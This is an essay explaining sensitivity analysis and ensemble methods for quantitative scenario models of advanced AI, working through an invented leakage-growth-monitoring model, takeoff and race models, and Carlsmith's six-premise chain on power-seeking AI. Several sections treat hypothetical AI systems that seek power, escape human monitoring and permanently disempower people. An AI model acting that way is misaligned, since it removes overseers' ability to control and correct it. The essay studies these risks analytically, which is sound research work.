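# Sensitivity analysis and parameter ensembles for comparing levers in scenario models of advanced AI

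## Scenario models of advanced AI and what it means to rank their parameters

A scenario model of advanced AI is a set of equations, or a chain of probabilities, that turns assumptions about AI development into outcomes. The assumptions may concern how fast computing power grows, how hard it is to make AI systems do what their developers intend, how intensely states compete, or how well people can check what the systems are doing. Most of the outcomes, such as a lasting loss of human control over AI, have never been observed. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much an outcome depends on each assumption. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), which reviews practice across academic disciplines, adopts the standard definition, in which the analyst apportions the uncertainty in a model's output to the different sources of uncertainty in its input. The result is usually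 a ranking of the assumptions by influence. Readers tend to treat the top-ranked assumption as the one to work on first, though this is only sometimes right.

People build these models partly because direct forecasting of advanced AI has a poor record. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI strategy, points out that surveyed AI experts disagree widely and that their answers change with the wording of the question. It adds that in one forecasting tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of past predictions) still disagreed about AI risk after months of debate. It advises judging a strategy against several plausible futures instead of a single predicted one. Risk engineers have another reason to build such models, which is that even experienced assessors struggle to put a probability on a complex scenario as a whole. *Adapting Probabilistic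 Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) therefore recommends breaking the scenario into steps that assessors can estimate separately.

Not every scenario exercise is a model in this sense. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five year-by-year stories about the AI transition and placed them on a chart by speed of progress and concentration of development, in positions they call approximate. Stories like these can make a future vivid to a policymaker, but nobody can run them many times to count how often they end badly. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 parameters and 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 distinct scenarios. That is too many to write as stories, but a computer can run a large sample of them once someone has written the equations.

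### Inputs, equations, outcome, line

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a general method for estimating risk. The modeller splits a process into sub-events, gives each one a probability distribution, specifies how the sub-events depend on one another, and chooses a function that combines them into a single total. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value for every sub-event and calculates the total. The estimated risk is the share of runs in which the total passes a chosen threshold. Perrier applies the method to a logistics chain of demand forecasting, warehouse picking and last-mile delivery. Models of AI catastrophe have much the same structure but far less data to inform them.

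The modeller has to choose the threshold that separates good outcomes from bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost any real influence over the future. If a modeller counts only extinction as failure, the probability of failure will usually be lower than if they count all three, and it can't be higher.

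When the outcome is a continuous quantity, the threshold between good and bad runs can be set almost anywhere. *dynamical models of ai governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, tracks what share of the AI labour that builds new AI systems is uncooperative with human oversight. The group treats a run as high-risk if that share goes above 10%, a figure it calls somewhat arbitrary. By this definition, 35% of its sampled runs end well. Of the high-risk runs, 12% settle between 10% and 20%, so raising the threshold to 20% would increase the share of good runs to about 43%, with no change to any equation or input.

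### Four kinds of model

The oldest and simplest scenario models in AI work are chains of conditional probabilities. The modeller divides a catastrophe into premises, estimates the probability of each premise given the ones before it, and multiplies. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a well-known example, gives an overall probability above 10% by 2070.

Takeoff and timeline models describe how AI progress feeds back into AI research, and they output a date or a speed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether progress could keep accelerating without new hardware or extra human researchers.

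Race and agreement models include two or more developers or states, and each one's progress affects the others' risks and choices. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long a mutual pause can hold before a secret advance by one side would leave the other too little time to respond.

The remaining kind of model follows AI systems as they shape their successors, with good or bad traits passing from one generation to the next. EleutherAI's model is of this kind. The kinds can overlap, as in Gan's race model, which contains a takeoff model. There is good reason to suspect that the choice of model structure matters as much as any parameter value within it.

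### A small invented example

Published models are too large to check by hand, so the following example uses an invented model with three inputs. Its numbers are made up, so they are not evidence about the real risk from AI.

Suppose that failure occurs when

L × G > M.

L is leakage, the amount of unwanted behaviour that developers accidentally let into new AI systems. G is growth, the factor by which that behaviour multiplies as the systems help build their successors. M is monitoring, the amount people can catch and correct. People lose control if leakage times growth exceeds monitoring; otherwise they keep it.

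| Parameter | Median | Standard deviation of the natural logarithm | Middle 90% of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage L | 1.65 | 1.2 | 0.23 to 11.9 |
| Growth G | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 to 2.3 |
| Monitoring M | 1 | 0.3 | 0.61 to 1.6 |

L, G and M are the model's parameters, the numbers it needs as input. A parameter's prior is the range and distribution the modeller gives it before running the model. All three priors here are lognormal, meaning that the natural logarithm of the parameter follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). A lognormal quantity is always positive and is as likely to exceed twice its median as to fall below half of it. The example also assumes that the parameters are independent, so knowing the value of one gives no information about the others. Real parameters may well not be independent.

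The central setting assigns every parameter the modeller's best single guess, which here is its median. At this setting, L × G is 1.65 and M is 1, so the model returns failure, but the output doesn't show how close the result was to the opposite outcome.

An ensemble supplies that sense. It is many runs of the same model, each with parameter values drawn from the priors. One run might draw L = 0.6, G = 1.2 and M = 0.9. L × G is then 0.72, which is less than M, so control holds. Another might draw L = 3, G = 0.8 and M = 1.1. L × G is then 2.4, which is greater than M, so control fails. The outcome probability is the share of runs that end in a given outcome, weighted by the priors. Random draws from the priors already include this weighting because likely values are drawn more often. A modeller who runs an even grid of values instead has to weight each run by its prior probability.

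For a model this small, algebra can replace the computer. Take logarithms of both sides of the condition, and failure occurs when

ln L + ln G − ln M > 0.

Call the left-hand side the margin. A sum or difference of independent normal quantities is itself normal, so the margin is normal, and two numbers describe it completely. Its mean is ln 1.65 + ln 1 − ln 1, which is 0.5. Its variance is the sum of the three variances,

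1.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 1.44 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 1.78.

The variance of ln M adds to the total in spite of the minus sign, because not knowing M blurs the margin whichever way M pushes it. The standard deviation is the square root of 1.78, or 1.33. Zero, the line between control and failure, therefore lies 0.5 / 1.33 = 0.375 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal quantity lands above such a point 65% of the time. The outcome probability for failure is 65%. (EleutherAI's ensemble also ends badly in 65% of its runs. The match has no significance.)

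The margin resembles what Sienicki and Sienicki call the capability–control gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and what institutions can restrain. They warn that neither side has an agreed measure and that the gap does not give a probability of catastrophe. The example avoids this problem only because its units and distributions are stipulated.

The 65% probability of failure therefore depends on both the model and the priors. Lowering only the median of L from 1.65 to 1 reduces the probability to exactly 50%, while raising it to 2.72 increases the probability to 77%. If the original priors are kept but failure requires L × G to exceed twice M, the probability is 44%. All of these differences come from modelling judgements and require no change in the world.

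Careful modellers put the same condition on their own results. Tadepalli finds an intelligence explosion in 49% of 200,000 draws from input distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and adds that this share is "not the probability" of one. In Gan's race model, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% probability of catastrophe because Gan took that figure from an earlier scenario and fitted the equations to reproduce it. The 75% is therefore an input, and quoting it as a finding would be a mistake. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe from four components, notes that experts' guesses at the total range from 0% to almost 100%, and declines to make a prediction.

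A conditional probability can still be useful, because someone who accepts the model and the priors can rank the parameters by how much changing each one would shift the 65%.

### Three questions that one ranking can blur

The question of which of L, G and M matters most has at least three readings, and a parameter can rank first on one reading and last on another.

An analyst may want to find the drivers, which are the parameters whose uncertainty accounts for much of the spread in outcomes. Specialists call this factor prioritisation, which *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) describes as finding the inputs whose reduced uncertainty would most reduce the uncertainty of the output. A driver must have both an effect on the outcome and a wide prior. Gravity strongly affects whether a bridge stands up, but engineers know its strength, so it adds no uncertainty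 about the bridge. Two modellers who agree on every equation can therefore disagree about the drivers because one is more confident about a parameter than the other.

A policymaker usually wants to know instead which change would improve the outcomes most. The relevant parameters are levers, those that some actor can change on purpose. A lever's ranking depends on how far the actor can move it, in which direction, and with what resources, while the width of its prior is mostly irrelevant. Convergence Analysis observes that a parameter one actor cannot change may be a lever for another. For example, a national government might double the resources that go into monitoring across an industry, while a small company cannot change the industry's monitoring. EleutherAI separates levers from other uncertainties in its results, with one list of ways the world might turn out to be easier to manage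 than its central estimate and another of ways people might make it safer by investing more.

Pinning down the main driver shrinks the spread of outcomes more than pinning down anything else, but the main driver is the fact most worth learning only if two further conditions hold. One is that every factor costs the same to determine. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), a study of software testing, explicitly makes this assumption when it says that factor prioritisation identifies the factor most deserving of measurement. But leakage might take years of research to measure, while monitoring might take an afternoon with a budget spreadsheet.

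The other condition is that a fact has value for a decision only if some possible answer would change what the decision-maker does. If a regulator will double monitoring whatever the level of leakage, L, then knowing L perfectly is worth nothing to that choice, even if L accounts for most of the uncertainty about failure. Learning L might be very valuable to a regulator who would double monitoring only if leakage were high.

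Published work moves easily between these questions. Tadepalli calculates that learning the rate of efficiency progress (how quickly AI systems get more research done per unit of computing power) would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. That answers the question about drivers. Tadepalli then says that better measures of efficiency progress have the highest value of information for assessing whether an explosion is plausible. This is defensible because the claim is limited to assessment. But the model includes no decision, options or measurement costs, so it can't show that knowing the rate would help a government or laboratory make a better choice.

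Even for a single well-defined question, a ranking leaves out important information. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes three parameters whose importance scores, scaled to sum to one, are 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02. An analyst could reasonably collect data on the second parameter first and fix the third at any sensible value. If the scores were 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32, the ranking would be the same, but there would be little reason to take either step. The paper also cautions that rankings and scores together are often incomplete when parameters interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of the others. The growth and leakage example, though small, has such an interaction, because extra growth does little harm when leakage is tiny but may be decisive when leakage is already near the threshold.

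## Changing one parameter at a time

One-at-a-time analysis is the simplest way to find out how much a parameter matters. The analyst starts from the central setting, changes one parameter while the others keep their central values, and records how the outcome changes, then resets that parameter before moving on to the next. Tarantola and Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, call this the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis in the literature, and they want modellers to stop relying on it. The analyst may move the parameter slightly, across its plausible range, or until the answer changes.

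### A small nudge

Local sensitivity is the effect of a very small change. In mathematical terms it is a partial derivative, the slope of the output as one input changes and the rest stay fixed. In the invented model of leakage, growth and monitoring, control fails when L × G exceeds M. That yes-or-no outcome has no useful slope, because a tiny nudge almost always leaves it as it was. The ratio R = L × G / M does have one, and control fails whenever R is above 1. At the central setting L is 1.65 and both G and M are 1, so R is 1.65 and the slopes are

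∂R/∂L = G / M = 1

∂R/∂G = L / M = 1.65

∂R/∂M = −L × G / M² = −1.65.

The slopes depend on the units, so the larger slope for growth doesn't mean that growth matters more than leakage. An analyst who measured leakage in units half the size would get half the slope. Elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input, doesn't depend on the units. The analyst finds it by multiplying the slope by the input and dividing by the output. For leakage that gives 1 × 1.65 / 1.65 = 1, for growth 1.65 × 1 / 1.65 = 1, and for monitoring −1.65 × 1 / 1.65 = −1. A 1% rise in leakage or growth raises R by 1%, and a 1% rise in monitoring lowers it by about 1%.

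All three elasticities are equal in size, so the parameters tie on this measure. The tie follows from the equation and doesn't reflect how uncertain each parameter is or how far anyone could change it.

### From a low value to a high one

A tornado diagram takes into account how uncertain each parameter is. The analyst picks a low and a high value for each parameter, often the 10th and 90th percentiles of its prior, and runs the model at both. A horizontal bar for each parameter spans the two results. The bars are sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the diagram the funnel shape it is named for.

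The margin, ln L + ln G − ln M, is the natural quantity to plot for the small example. It is 0.5 at the central setting and positive whenever control fails.

| Parameter | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Margin at 10th percentile | Margin at 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage L | 0.35 | 7.7 | −1.04 | 2.04 |
| Growth G | 0.53 | 1.9 | −0.14 | 1.14 |
| Monitoring M | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

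Leakage's bar is four times as long as monitoring's, entirely because of the priors, since their elasticities are the same. The bars for leakage and growth cross zero, so either parameter could change the outcome within its range. Monitoring's bar stays above zero, so even a high value of monitoring doesn't prevent loss of control if leakage and growth are at their medians.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) is an early application of the low-to-high swing to AI. Its Full Takeoff Model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in the largest training run, scaled up for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times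 as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. As AI systems improve, they take over more of the research, which speeds up further progress. With every parameter at its best guess, the transition from 20% to all tasks takes about five years.

Davidson then moved each parameter from a "conservative" value, which generally slows takeoff, to an "aggressive" one, which generally speeds it up, and held the others fixed. He ranked seven parameters by their effect on takeoff speed:

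1. the effective compute needed to train AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks
2. the size of the gap between that and AI that can do 20% of them
3. the parallelisation penalty, or how far short of double the pace falls when research effort doubles
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how badly the tasks that AI can't yet do hold up research
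7. how far longer thinking by a trained AI can make up for a smaller training run.

The forecasts are now out of date. They use inputs from early 2023 and put the median date for full automation at 2043, and newer models such as the AI Futures Model cover much of the same ground. The ranking is still a good example of the method, though Epoch AI, which coded the model, calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The ranking also applies only to takeoff speed. A narrower gap makes takeoff faster, but with the final training requirement held fixed, it delays the arrival of fully capable AI because systems good enough to help with research come later. A parameter value that is aggressive for takeoff speed can therefore be conservative for arrival dates.

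*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, shows the same dependence on the outcome. It models the effect of AI on the US economy up to 2030 in a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. As robustness checks, Korinek, Jones and colleagues change one assumption and rerun the scenario with everything else unchanged.

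One check varies the supply of capital, meaning how readily investors provide more machines and computers when the return on them rises. The model expresses this as an elasticity, with a standard value of 3. Raising it from 1 to infinity in the extreme scenario moves the average wage in 2030 from 9.2% below the no-AI path to 30.1% above it. The other check varies how slowly wages in cognitive jobs adjust. Going from fully flexible to very rigid wages moves the average wage only from 1.6% to 11.9% above the path, but it raises unemployment among cognitive workers from 2.6% to 24.0%. A tornado diagram of average wages would rank capital supply far above wage rigidity, even without the infinite value, which is a theoretical limit, and would not show the large effect of rigidity on unemployment.

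### The value at which the answer changes

In threshold analysis, the analyst moves one parameter until the outcome flips or a different choice becomes best, and reports the value at which that happens.

In the small example, control holds if leakage falls from 1.65 to 1, if growth falls from 1 to 0.61, or if monitoring rises from 1 to 1.65. Each is a change by a factor of 1.65, because the elasticities are equal in size. Under the priors, the probability that a parameter lies on the safe side of its threshold is 34% for leakage, 16% for growth and 5% for monitoring.

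A threshold depends on the central values of the other parameters, but not on the prior of the parameter being varied. Two people who disagree about the plausible range of leakage can still agree that the outcome depends on whether it is above or below 1. EleutherAI reports thresholds of this kind for its model of successive AI generations. The economic scenarios also contain one, though it is located only roughly, between capital supply elasticities of 1 and 3. AI lowers the average wage in both the substantial and the extreme scenario when the elasticity is 1, and raises it in both when the elasticity is 3. Anyone worried about average pay therefore has a fairly specific economic quantity to investigate.

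*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) uses thresholds to study when states would race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain) and when they would pause. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that no state would find it in its interest to stop. The paper models two states that each choose to race or to pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which harms both sides. A state that pauses develops safely but more slowly, and can still win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. C is the harm from loss of control.

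How large must C be before pausing is the better choice? If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If the rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here s is the chance that racing stays safe, 0.85, and q is the state's chance of losing when both sides do the same thing. B, the boost from racing, equals (1 − s)/σ. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one side always wins, so σ behaves more like luck in the contest.

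For two evenly matched states, q is 0.5 and the formulas give the following thresholds, in units of the value of a safe win. The last row is an added variation that replaces the original 15% risk with 5%.

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, s = 0.85 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
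| Safer racing, s = 0.95 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the starting case, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each does best by copying the other, so a moratorium depends on trust. A smaller prize or more uncertainty lowers both thresholds. Safer racing raises the lower threshold because there is less danger to avoid by pausing. It lowers the upper one because safer racing is also slower in this model, so a state that pauses falls less far behind a rival that races.

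The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes to argue that states increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, and that a moratorium may be closer to their interests than people assume. This evidence helps show whether the perceived cost is rising. But none of it measures C on a scale where a safe win counts as 1, so it can't show whether any government is near 1.6, let alone 8.9. The thresholds do show that the claim that a pause is always against a state's interest depends on an assumption about C, which its defenders should state.

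### What lies away from the centre

The results of a one-at-a-time analysis hold around the central setting and may fail elsewhere. In the small example, changing monitoring within its range could not flip the outcome. If the central value of leakage were 1.3 instead of 1.65, monitoring's bar would run from −0.12 to 0.65 and cross zero, even though nothing about monitoring had changed.

The economic scenarios show the same thing on a larger scale. Moving the capital supply elasticity from 1 to infinity shifts the average wage by about 7 percentage points in the substantial scenario and about 39 in the extreme scenario. How much capital supply matters therefore depends on how capable and widespread AI turns out to be, which is what people are most unsure about.

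The central setting is also not always typical of the model. Davidson's best guesses give a takeoff of about five years, while the median of 10,000 runs with varied parameters is about three. Part of the reason is that some combinations of parameters make no sense. If fully capable AI is easy to train, a very wide gap between it and AI that can do 20% of tasks would imply that today's systems are already automating a noticeable share of the economy, which they aren't. Davidson redrew parameters in the ensemble until they avoided that implication. Changing one parameter at a time can produce such a combination without any warning.

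The method's other weakness is that it misses interactions, because it never moves two parameters together. In the small example, control still fails if only growth falls to 0.75 (R = 1.24) or only monitoring rises to 1.3 (R = 1.27), so a one-at-a-time table would list each change as having "no effect". With both changes, R is 0.95 and control holds.

Adding up separate effects can also produce nonsense. In the moratorium game, reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the threshold for pausing against a racing rival by 3.0, and doubling the uncertainty lowers it by 6.7. Subtracting both from the original threshold of 8.9 gives −0.8, which would mean that a state pauses even if losing control does it no harm. Making both changes in the formula gives a threshold of 1.2.

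Korinek and colleagues include one case that changes several assumptions at once. They start from the substantial scenario, make capital supply inelastic, and use the extreme scenario's values for the share of AI use that replaces workers, the difficulty of finding a new job, and the lack of new tasks for people. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls by 4.3% of no-AI GDP. Inelastic capital alone would lower labour income by about 1.4% of no-AI GDP, based on the GDP and labour share in their robustness check. The rest of the loss may come partly from the separate effects of the other changes and partly from interactions between assumptions. Separating the two requires methods that divide the variation in an outcome among parameters and their combinations.

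*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), by Saltelli and Annoni, offers a geometric proof that changing one parameter at a time is inefficient. If each parameter's range is rescaled to length one, the possible settings of two parameters fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and so on. Every point that a one-at-a-time analysis visits lies inside the largest ball that fits in this box. The ball, which in two dimensions is a circle, takes up 79% of the square and 52% of the cube, but only 0.25% of the box when there are ten parameters. Saltelli cites the remaining 99.75% in *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article for general readers in UABDivulga. As an example of what an analysis could miss there, he gives a chemical reaction that explodes only at certain combinations of inputs.

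### Why modellers keep using it

The 99.75% measures how much of the space the analyst leaves unvisited, not how wrong the ranking is. According to UABDivulga, the results are good when the model is linear. They can also be good when each parameter has a curved effect, provided the effects are additive and the analyst sweeps each range in full. The margin in the small example is additive in this way, so its three bars predict the margin exactly at every corner of the box. The surprises arise with the yes-or-no question about control. However, a modeller usually can't tell whether effects are additive without changing some parameters together.

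Changing one parameter at a time also takes far fewer runs than testing every combination. The study mentioned earlier has 14 parameters with 47 possible values in total, which give over 15 million combinations. Trying every value one at a time takes 34 runs, one for the central setting and one for each of the 33 other values. If each run takes a day, the 34 runs take about a month, while running every combination would be impossible.

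The results are also easy to interpret, because any difference in the outcome must come from the one parameter that changed, and a reader can check whether the explanation makes sense. With fully flexible wages in the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs falls 42% below the no-AI path and unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6%. With very rigid wages, pay ends up 2.8% above that path and unemployment is 24%. These two runs show that rigidity turns pay cuts into job losses, whereas a table of variance shares would show only that rigidity matters.

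Finding thresholds is probably the best reason to keep the method. A decision-maker often needs to judge only whether an uncertain quantity is above or below a threshold, which doesn't require knowing its whole distribution. The threshold still depends on the central setting, so a careful analyst repeats the search from several central settings. Korinek and colleagues in effect do this when they rerun both the substantial and the extreme scenario, and the extreme runs show how much more capital supply matters when AI is powerful.

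## Running a model across an ensemble of parameter settings

Searching for a threshold from several central settings covers a little of the parameter space that a one-at-a-time analysis misses. An ensemble covers much more of it because every run uses new values for all the parameters at once.

### From priors to a count

After choosing the priors, the modeller has to decide how to draw settings from them. Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws each setting independently, so by chance it may take several values from one part of a range and none from another. Latin hypercube sampling covers each parameter's range evenly, though it can still miss particular combinations of values. For 100 runs, the modeller divides each prior into 100 slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and shuffles the values before combining them with those of the other parameters. This method helps most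 when the model is so slow that the modeller can run it only a few hundred times.

Some settings contradict what people already know, and the modeller should discard them, as Davidson did with those that implied too much automation today. In the invented model of leakage, growth and monitoring, suppose that records from existing systems rule out leakage above 5. About 18% of draws exceed this limit, and nearly all of them end in failure. Discarding them lowers the probability of failure from 65% to 57%. If the records ruled out high values of L × G instead, the filter would also make the two parameters negatively correlated, because the remaining draws with high leakage would tend to have low growth. Filtering changes the priors, so the modeller should report the rule and the number of draws it removed.

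The modeller then runs the model on each remaining setting, classifies each run as good or bad, and counts. If a share p of N independent runs end badly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / N).

The standard error is the typical gap between the share observed in the runs and the share that an unlimited number of runs would give. With p = 0.65 and 1,000 runs, it is 1.5 percentage points, so the observed share is probably within 3 points of the unlimited-run share. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs. For rare outcomes, the error is larger relative to the estimate. If 1% of 1,000 runs end badly, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, almost a third of the estimate.

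Sampling error measures how much a result varies because the draws are random, not whether the priors are right. Tadepalli's 200,000 draws give the 49% share of intelligence explosions a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, but if the input distributions are wrong, more draws will shrink that error without correcting the estimate. In the invented example, lowering the median of leakage caused a 15-point drop, ten times the standard error from 1,000 runs.

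### Comparing the good runs with the bad ones

Once the ensemble exists, an analyst can use regional sensitivity analysis to rank the parameters without running the model again or calculating shares of variance. The method sorts the runs into good and bad outcomes and compares each parameter's values in the two groups. A parameter whose values differ sharply between the groups helps to separate good outcomes from bad ones, while one with the same distribution in both probably had little effect by itself.

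For a very large ensemble of the invented model, the comparison looks like this.

| Parameter | Failing runs with the parameter above its median | Controlled runs with the parameter above its median |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage L | 74% | 6% |
| Growth G | 59% | 34% |
| Monitoring M | 45% | 59% |

Leakage separates the groups best. Monitoring separates them least, and its difference is in the opposite direction because more monitoring prevents failure. Its effect is still visible here, although monitoring could not change the outcome in the tornado diagram, where leakage and growth were held at their medians. The ensemble includes many runs in which leakage and growth leave the outcome close enough for monitoring to change it. Instead of comparing the groups at the median, analysts often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

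The method can overlook parameters that matter only in combination. Suppose two agencies each pick one of two safety protocols at random, and control fails whenever the protocols differ. Each agency uses the first protocol in half of the failing runs and half of the successful ones. Comparing failing runs with successful ones therefore shows no difference in either agency's choices, even though the two choices together determine the outcome.

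Scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert set out in 2010, is a method for finding such combinations. The analyst uses a search algorithm to look for a simple "box", a set of limits on a few parameters, in which failures concentrate. The analyst then judges the box by its coverage, the share of all failures it contains, and its density, the share of runs inside it that fail.

| Box in the invented model | Coverage | Density |
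|---|---|---|
| L above 1 | 91% | 89% |
| L above 1.65 | 74% | 96% |
| L above 1 and G above 1 | 50% | 98% |

Tightening a box usually raises its density and lowers its coverage, so the analyst has to decide which matters more. An analyst who wants an early warning might prefer the first box because it misses few failures, while one looking for conditions under which failure is almost certain might prefer the third. Either box is easier to explain to a policymaker than a list of scores, because it describes a situation that people could look out for. But coverage and density depend on how often the priors produce each setting, so a different prior for leakage would change the figures for all three boxes.

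### Carlsmith's chain

Some of the first ensembles in AI risk used chains of conditional probabilities. Three early works, from 2021 to 2023, still help show how the method behaves, but their probabilities are poor guides to current opinion because they come from people judging much weaker AI systems than today's. Researchers continue to build such chains. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of risk, including sudden and gradual loss of control.

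In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or political strategy. His argument is a chain of six premises about the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true |
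|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
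| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5% in April 2021. He revised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Local sensitivity can't rank these premises because the outcome is their product, so each has an elasticity of 1. But the premises differ in how far they could rise. Becoming certain of either premise 3 or premise 5 would raise the product from 5.1% to 12.8%, while becoming certain of premise 6 would raise it only to 5.4%.

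Carlsmith warns that people estimating the later premises may struggle to imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. A panel of superforecasters later gave estimates for the same premises. In 2023 their aggregate estimate for the whole chain was 1%, but multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives only 0.2%. Poor conditioning may explain part of the gap, and part may arise because the product of several medians is not generally the median of the products.

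### Sampling the disagreement between people

Carlsmith's 5% estimate uses a single probability for each premise. In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist writing under the pseudonym Froolow asked what happens when those probabilities are uncertain. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. For the survey, Froolow adapted Carlsmith's chain of premises by assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, had been invented, and by adding a step to exclude catastrophes in which people deliberately give an AI a destructive task. Multiplying the respondents' average answers for the six steps gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

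Froolow then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study why people see no sign of alien civilisations. Each run picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps separately, then multiplied the six answers. Froolow reported a geometric mean risk of about 1.6% across 5,000 runs. About half of the runs had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

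The runs cluster at the low end because a single low answer can make the product of a whole chain low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%. A sixth answer can't raise it, since even an answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

Froolow also carried out a regional sensitivity analysis, without calling it that, by comparing "safe" runs (risk below 3%) with "dangerous" ones (risk above 35%). Answers about incentives to build AGI were distributed almost identically in both groups. Low answers about the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) were common in the safe runs and almost absent from the dangerous ones. Answers about whether people could contain a power-seeking AI also separated the groups well.

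The essay is inconsistent about which step best separates low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. Froolow writes at one point that containment would be the most informative step about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, but says in the conclusion that the difficulty of alignment is the best early way to tell the two kinds of world apart. Froolow compared the curves by eye. Calculating the largest gap between the curves for each step would have shown which step separated the two groups better. The comparison also leaves out every run with a risk between 3% and 35%.

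A one-at-a-time check casts doubt on another of the essay's findings. The self-described experts' average answers multiply to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group, and Froolow attributes almost all of this difference to the containment step. But replacing only the whole group's containment answer, 57.0%, with the experts' 75.9% raises the total to 24.9%, which closes a little over half of the gap. The experts were also more pessimistic about several other steps.

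Running the model 5,000 times makes the sampling error small, but the runs only recombine the answers of 42 people. When Froolow used the experts' answers alone, the share of runs below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%. When Froolow removed outlying answers in a later discussion with readers, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to around 7%, so the headline result depended heavily on a few extreme answers.

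The reshuffling itself is a more serious problem, because it assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others. Suppose one expert gives 20% for each of six steps and another gives 90%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives totals of 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average answer for each step is 55% and the average total is only 2.8%. Most of the mixed runs use a combination of answers that neither expert gave. Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" but does not think this objection is fatal.

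Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, built an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in the modelling software Analytica. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, had asked several reviewers to estimate the probabilities of the six premises. The Analytica model fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise, then samples from all six distributions. Users can enter their own probabilities, choose how much weight to give each reviewer, and weigh the chain against broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have come true.

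The reviewers disagreed widely, and the median of their totals was 9.15%. But with the fitted distributions, half of the draws fell below 1% and a tenth exceeded 15%. Martin and colleagues read this as a 50% probability that an expert would put the risk below 1%, which doesn't fit the reviewers' actual median. The model draws the premises independently, so it probably produces many imaginary reviewers who are less consistent than the real ones and give lower totals.

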